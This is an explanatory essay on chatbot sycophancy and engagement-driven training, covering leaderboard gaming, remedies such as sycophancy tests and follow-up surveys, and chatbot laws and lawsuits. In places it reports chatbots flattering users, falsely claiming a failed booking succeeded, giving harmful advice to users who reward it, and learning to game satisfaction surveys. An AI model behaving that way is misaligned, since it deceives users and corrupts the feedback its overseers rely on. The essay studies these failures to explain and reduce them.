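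*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately on the leaderboard and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before the Llama 4 release. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 8 points, the highest score would be about 16 points too high on average, enough to turn an even contest into a predicted win rate of 52.3%. If the versions also differed in tone, Meta would have been selecting for whatever tone won votes.

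Data from the site helps too. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. When they trained a model on a large proportion of this data, its win rate on a test built from the site's questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LM Arena disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any developer may test models before release. It also offers rankings that adjust for length and formatting, which removes some of the reward for style. Adjusting for flattery would be much harder, because nobody has labelled every answer for it.

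### How far does the comparison with social media go?

AI developers arguably have less to gain from engagement than Facebook did. Businesses pay them for work that has to be correct, and much of that work is easy to check, for example by running tests on code. Since developers often sell the same underlying model to companies and consumers, training it to please chat users could damage their most valuable product. OpenAI went back to GG partly to keep its gains in math and coding. But Meta showed with Llama 4 that a developer can tune a separate version for chat, which weakens this argument.

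Flattery can also damage a company's reputation. HH exposed OpenAI to ridicule within a weekend, and the company listed protection from legal and reputational harm among its goals in its *Model Spec* (2025). The risk to reputation discourages flattery most when people notice it, because customers who don't know they are being flattered won't complain. In Cheng's experiments, participants trusted the flattering chatbot more than the critical one.

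Users can switch chatbots more easily than social networks, because leaving a social network means losing touch with friends. Anyone can put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in a minute. Memory makes switching harder, since a chatbot that has learned about someone's job, health and family over two years is more useful to them than one that knows nothing about them. Easy switching encourages developers to give better advice only if users leave to get it. If users leave for a warmer tone, as some threatened to when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, competition pushes developers toward flattery, much as rivals push each other toward addictive designs in one version of Ichihashi and Kim's model.

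The biggest difference between chatbots and social networks is how much an hour of use costs the company. Social networks get posts from users for free and can show one more for almost nothing, whereas OpenAI's computing cost an estimated $9 billion or more in 2025, against $20 billion in revenue, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Chatbot companies therefore limit free use, while no social network limits scrolling to save money. One reason OpenAI gave for introducing ads was to let people use ChatGPT with fewer limits.

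This restraint may not last. If the cost of computing in the invented example fell from 10 cents an hour to 2, the profit on an hour with ads would rise from 5 cents to 13, and an extra hour of use by a subscriber would cost almost nothing. Keeping a promise not to optimize for time spent would then start to cost OpenAI a significant amount of money.

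## Which remedies fit a mistaken proxy, and which a chosen one?

Better information can help a developer that has misjudged its reward, but one that knows its reward works against users, and profits from it, needs a reason to change it. Most remedies that companies propose provide information. New laws mostly try to give developers a reason to change, but they usually regulate what a chatbot does rather than what its developer rewards.

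### Tests that can stop a launch

When OpenAI promised to let doubts about a model's behavior block a release, it also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model before its release. Volunteers might notice flattery that a test misses, but a test is easier to enforce because the developer can set the passing score in advance.

A sycophancy test is also cheap to run, since software can collect and grade the answers. Suppose the current model flatters users in 10% of answers and a candidate does so in 11.4%, as in the earlier example of picking the most popular of eight candidates. A developer needs about 7,600 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. With 500 answers each, it would detect the rise only about one time in nine. A developer could therefore truthfully say it tests for sycophancy even if its test is too small to reliably detect such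 a rise.

Comparing each model only with the previous release can miss gradual drift. If flattery rises from 10% of answers to 17% over five releases, by 1.4 percentage points each time, a rule that blocks rises of more than two points will let every release through. Comparing each candidate with the original model would catch the drift at the second release. Anderson and colleagues recommend running the same tests after every major update and checking whether some groups of users get more affirmation than others. The second check matters because the models that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful advice only to the users who rewarded it.

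Long holdouts can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. A developer could keep a random 1% of users on an old model for six months, then ask them and other users about their sleep, friendships and regrets. With a billion users, the developer could easily collect enough answers to detect a small effect. However, developers release new models so often that the holdout would measure the combined effect of many changes, and the people in it would miss safety improvements.

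### Asking again a week later

Better labels can correct the reward itself, and the simplest source of them is informed raters. Williams's simulated users rewarded a chatbot for claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, which raters who could see the booking record wouldn't do. But nobody has an equivalent record for advice about a marriage, where the user may be the only person who ever learns how it turned out.

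Developers could therefore ask users days or weeks later whether an answer helped or whether they regret acting on it. Anderson and colleagues suggest using these follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training once researchers have validated them. They describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- **Signs of good advice in a single reply.** Raters check, for example, whether a reply invites the user to consider the other person's view and supports the user without endorsing everything they say. Follow-up answers can show whether these signs go with better outcomes.
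- **A model that predicts the outcome.** It reads an unfinished conversation and estimates what the user will say later.
- **Comparisons of whole conversations.** The developer trains the chatbot to prefer conversations that ended in less regret.

The second method rewards each reply by how much it changes the predicted outcome, rather than giving one late reward for the whole conversation. Suppose the outcome model gives a conversation a 60% chance of helping the user. A frank reply would raise that estimate to 66%, and a flattering one would lower it to 57%. The developer can then reward the frank reply with 0.06 and penalize the flattering one by 0.03, without waiting to hear from that user.

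If each reward is the change in the prediction, the rewards over a conversation add up to the last prediction minus the first. If the prediction rises from 60% to 70%, the total reward is 0.10 whether that takes three replies or thirty, so the chatbot gains nothing by prolonging the conversation. This is a form of potential-based shaping, a standard technique that gives a model more frequent feedback without changing which behavior is best. The technique doesn't help if the developer has asked the wrong question or the outcome model predicts badly.

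Follow-ups produce little data. If a developer asks a million people and 2% reply, it gets 20,000 answers, whereas OpenAI was collecting millions of comparisons a day. The people who reply may also be unrepresentative. Suppose advice harmed 100 of 1,000 users, and 1% of the harmed users and 3% of the others reply to the survey. On average, the developer would get one reply from a harmed user and 27 from the others, and would estimate the rate of harm at 3.6% instead of 10%.

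Follow-up surveys are also slow. Meta released eight versions of its AI characters in eight months. If it had asked users about each version after four weeks, the answers would have arrived around the time it replaced that version.

The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. To learn from an answer, the developer has to keep a conversation about, say, a divorce until the user reports what happened. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) raises a similar concern about laws that make developers look for signs of suicidal thoughts, since complying may require storing and analyzing sensitive chats. Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible. That protects users, but it leaves even fewer answers, from a more self-selected group.

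A common and correct objection is that developers and models will game any survey once it becomes a target. A chatbot trained on "Did this help?" might learn to reassure people that its advice worked, or to give advice too vague to fail. One defense is to ask a second question, such as one about regret, and not use the answers in training or launch decisions. If answers to the first question improve and answers to the second don't, the model has probably learned to game the first question.

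### How a firm can adopt every remedy and change little

In the example of biased approval, users favor a flattering answer by 0.3 points in the moment but would value a frank one 0.5 points more on reflection. Suppose a developer builds a good model of the follow-up answers and gives it a weight of w, leaving 1 − w for immediate approval. The frank answer's lead is then

lead = 0.5 × w − 0.3 × (1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.3

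The frank answer wins only if w, the weight on users' long-term benefit, is above 37.5%. At 10%, the developer can say that it trains on long-term benefit, but the flattering answer still leads by 0.22 points.

A low weight doesn't prove bad faith, because an honest developer with noisy data could use the same weight as a cynical one with good data. If the follow-up data are so noisy that the model predicts a lead of only 0.1 for the frank answer, the developer would need a weight of 75% to change the outcome, and might reasonably hesitate to give a poor predictor that much influence.

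The other remedies also leave a developer room to keep a proxy it chose. It can set the passing score on a sycophancy test so that its favorite candidate passes, or end a holdout before unfavorable results appear. Changing a chosen proxy requires changing what the developer gains from it or who makes the choice.

### Changing what pays

Liability makes harm to users a cost to the firm. In the example with two rankings, the worse ranking earned $2.67 more over each user's lifetime when churn was 4.5%. A new California law on chatbots and children sets penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). If a $5,000 penalty applied to the worse ranking, it would outweigh the extra revenue whenever the chance of paying it for any given child exceeded about 1 in 1,900.

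Tripling the penalty for an intentional violation seems fair, but it gives executives a reason to avoid finding out about violations. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to investigate. The California law includes such a duty by requiring developers to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot.

Changing how developers make money can help without any legal threat. Flat subscriptions give them less reason than ads to prolong chats, though developers still benefit when users form a habit. Charging only for finished work, such as code that passes its tests, would remove most of the gain from long chats. It wouldn't suit emotional support, which has no comparable test.

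Some developers could also let a safety team stop a release. In April 2025, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone could object to HH, the sycophantic version, but evidently couldn't block it. A veto is more credible if the team's pay doesn't depend on usage, for the reasons Holmstrom and Milgrom give about bonuses. Executives can still overrule or replace the team, so the company should require whoever overrules it to sign a written explanation. That would bring the warning to whoever makes the decision and leave a record if they knowingly put usage first.

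A developer that restrains itself may lose users to one that doesn't. This objection is strong against voluntary promises but weaker against rules that bind everyone. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, for example, rival platforms can all gain from a common cap on addictiveness. The risk of losing users to rivals may help explain why OpenAI backed the California law, which limits children's time with chatbots by default, and why part of Meta's settlement with the states depends on its rivals. Supporting a common rule is also good publicity, and a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one.

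### Is it paternalistic to override engagement?

It isn't obvious that a developer or a legislature should refuse adults a flattering chatbot if they want one. Anderson and colleagues therefore propose an optional mode optimized for long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. It would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

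This answers the objection well for people who choose the mode, but few people change their settings. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about hiding like counts on posts. When people had to turn the feature on, 0.72% did. When Meta turned it on for them, 35% left it on. The default determined the outcome for about a third of people, so a company that leaves engagement as the default is influencing them too. But the other 65% switched the feature off, which suggests a protective default can leave people free to refuse it.

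Asking users later whether they regret a conversation is less paternalistic than having raters decide what is good for them, because users judge for themselves. The case for overriding users' judgment is strongest when they are children, and legislators have focused on children.

Even there, an outright ban is harder to defend than a default. A second California law, AB 1709, requires social media companies to drop features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a social media ban for that age group, cutting teenagers off from essential information.

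### What the law reaches

Almost all chatbot laws regulate only the behavior that users see, though they could also regulate the training objective, meaning what the developer rewards.

| Measure | Key date | Does it reach the training objective? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Main duties begin in July 2027 | Perhaps indirectly, through risk assessments and audits |
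| Oregon's and Washington's chatbot laws | Take effect in January 2027 | Not directly, though it could become evidence |
| EU Digital Services Act | Preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 | Yes for feeds, uncertain for chatbots |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened in September 2025 | It can ask about it but can't change it |
| States' lawsuits against OpenAI | June and October 2026 | Possibly, through evidence or a court order |
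| Investigation of OpenAI by 42 states | Subpoena in June 2026 | Yes, through documents |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if the users might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

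According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, an earlier draft would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It also required regular outside audits. Legislators removed both provisions before the bill passed. Even the draft regulated what a chatbot did, but a developer that rewarded longer chats would have found it hard to comply.

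Some of this returned in Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children disproportionately, discouraging them from taking breaks or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. By default, a child can use the chatbot for at most an hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits.

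Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties toward minors. California laws normally take effect in January, but most of the replacement duties don't start until July. The state may therefore not require break reminders for the first half of 2027.

A developer could meet the flattery rule by filtering what children see while still rewarding flattery in training. Legislators also dropped from the bill a broader duty to ensure that chatbots pose no unreasonable risk of harm to minors (CalMatters, 2026). That duty might have made it easier to challenge a developer's choice of reward.

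*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes Oregon's and Washington's rules for minors. Oregon requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to maximize engagement, or from making children feel guilty when they want to leave. Washington's longer list includes excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". The word "designed" may matter in court, because if a state can prove that a developer rewarded its model for longer chats, the developer will find it harder to argue that the praise had some other purpose.

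The European Commission opened cases against TikTok and Meta in 2024 under the Digital Services Act, partly over addictive design. Its preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 covered personalized recommendations, infinite scroll and autoplay. The Commission can demand explanations of a platform's algorithms, so it can examine what a feed optimizes. But EU legislators wrote the act for platforms and search engines, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either category.

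The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement, among other things. Their answers could describe the reward used to train their chatbots, but the commission would need a separate case or rule to make the companies change it.

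Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 for deceptive practices and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, drew users "further and further into engagement", and that Altman personally chose which features to release. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in their own courts in October. OpenAI replied that it already offers parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections, Newsroom America reports.

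Florida also treats sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The public evidence on the April 2025 update fits a misjudgment better. But a state that sues over deception mainly has to prove that OpenAI's safety claims misled people, so it could win without showing why OpenAI chose its reward. A court could then order changes to OpenAI's advertising without requiring changes to its training.

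The 42-state investigation has a better chance of answering that question. ConsumerAffairs reports in *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* that New York and California are leading it and that OpenAI says it is cooperating. According to eWeek, the subpoena covers advertising as well as engagement and sycophancy. Investigators could therefore compare what OpenAI earned from a behavior with what the company knew about it, though they may never publish what they find.

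### What would an auditor need to see?

Anderson and colleagues want developers to disclose whether they optimize each mode of a chatbot for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. None of the state chatbot laws described here requires that. Publishing the reward would be less risky for a chatbot than for a feed, where spammers can adapt their posts to the ranking formula.

An auditor would need to know what happens when the developer removes a term from the reward. A list of weights wouldn't show this, because a small weight on a signal that varies a lot can matter more than a large weight on one that hardly varies. Retraining a model for each term takes a lot of compute, but the auditor could start by switching off one term, rescoring answers the model has already written, and checking which ones then score highest.

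That would establish what a reward does. To learn why the developer uses it, the auditor would need records from all four levels of objective, from company targets down to the formula:

| Record | If the reward was a mistake | If the developer chose it knowingly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward terms and weights over time | The developer changes a term soon after learning of the harm | The term stays, or a similar one replaces it |
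| Tests with a term removed | Nobody ran them, or the results looked harmless | They showed that users did better and usage fell, and the term stayed |
| Rejected candidates and their scores | No available candidate was better for users | One was better for users but less popular |
| Approval notes, with dates and readers | The approvers hadn't seen the warning, or had good reason to doubt it | They accepted the warning and cited the gain in usage |
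| Targets and bonuses | They reward user outcomes as well as usage | They reward only usage, even after the warning |
| Cancelled studies | The cost or a weak design explains the decision | The developer ran similar studies of revenue without trouble |

Rejected candidate models are especially useful because they show what a developer gives up. Suppose the developer releases a model that has 1% more daily users than the runner-up but flatters people in three percentage points more of its answers. Two months later, it rejects a model with the same extra flattery but only 0.2% more daily users. It evidently accepts that much extra flattery for a 1% gain in users but not for a 0.2% gain. If it had released the second model too, it would seem to care very little about flattery.

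With dozens of such decisions, an auditor could fit a Bradley-Terry model to the developer's choices, much as developers fit one to raters' choices, to estimate how much extra usage the developer requires before accepting more flattery. Like any inference from behavior, the estimate could be wrong, because candidates also differ in speed, accuracy and cost, and executives can choose badly by their own standards. It would be evidence of a knowing choice only for decisions made after the approvers had seen the flattery scores and had reason to trust them.

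The audits under Adam's Law won't necessarily produce any of this. The first are due by January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which leaves out many companion apps. According to GovBuddy's text, auditors will get the documents they reasonably need to judge compliance, but a company could argue that testing the chatbot's answers is enough and that the reward used to train it is irrelevant. The company pays the auditor, though the fee doesn't depend on the result, and can restrict note-taking. The company doesn't have to publish more than a high-level summary, and the attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause.
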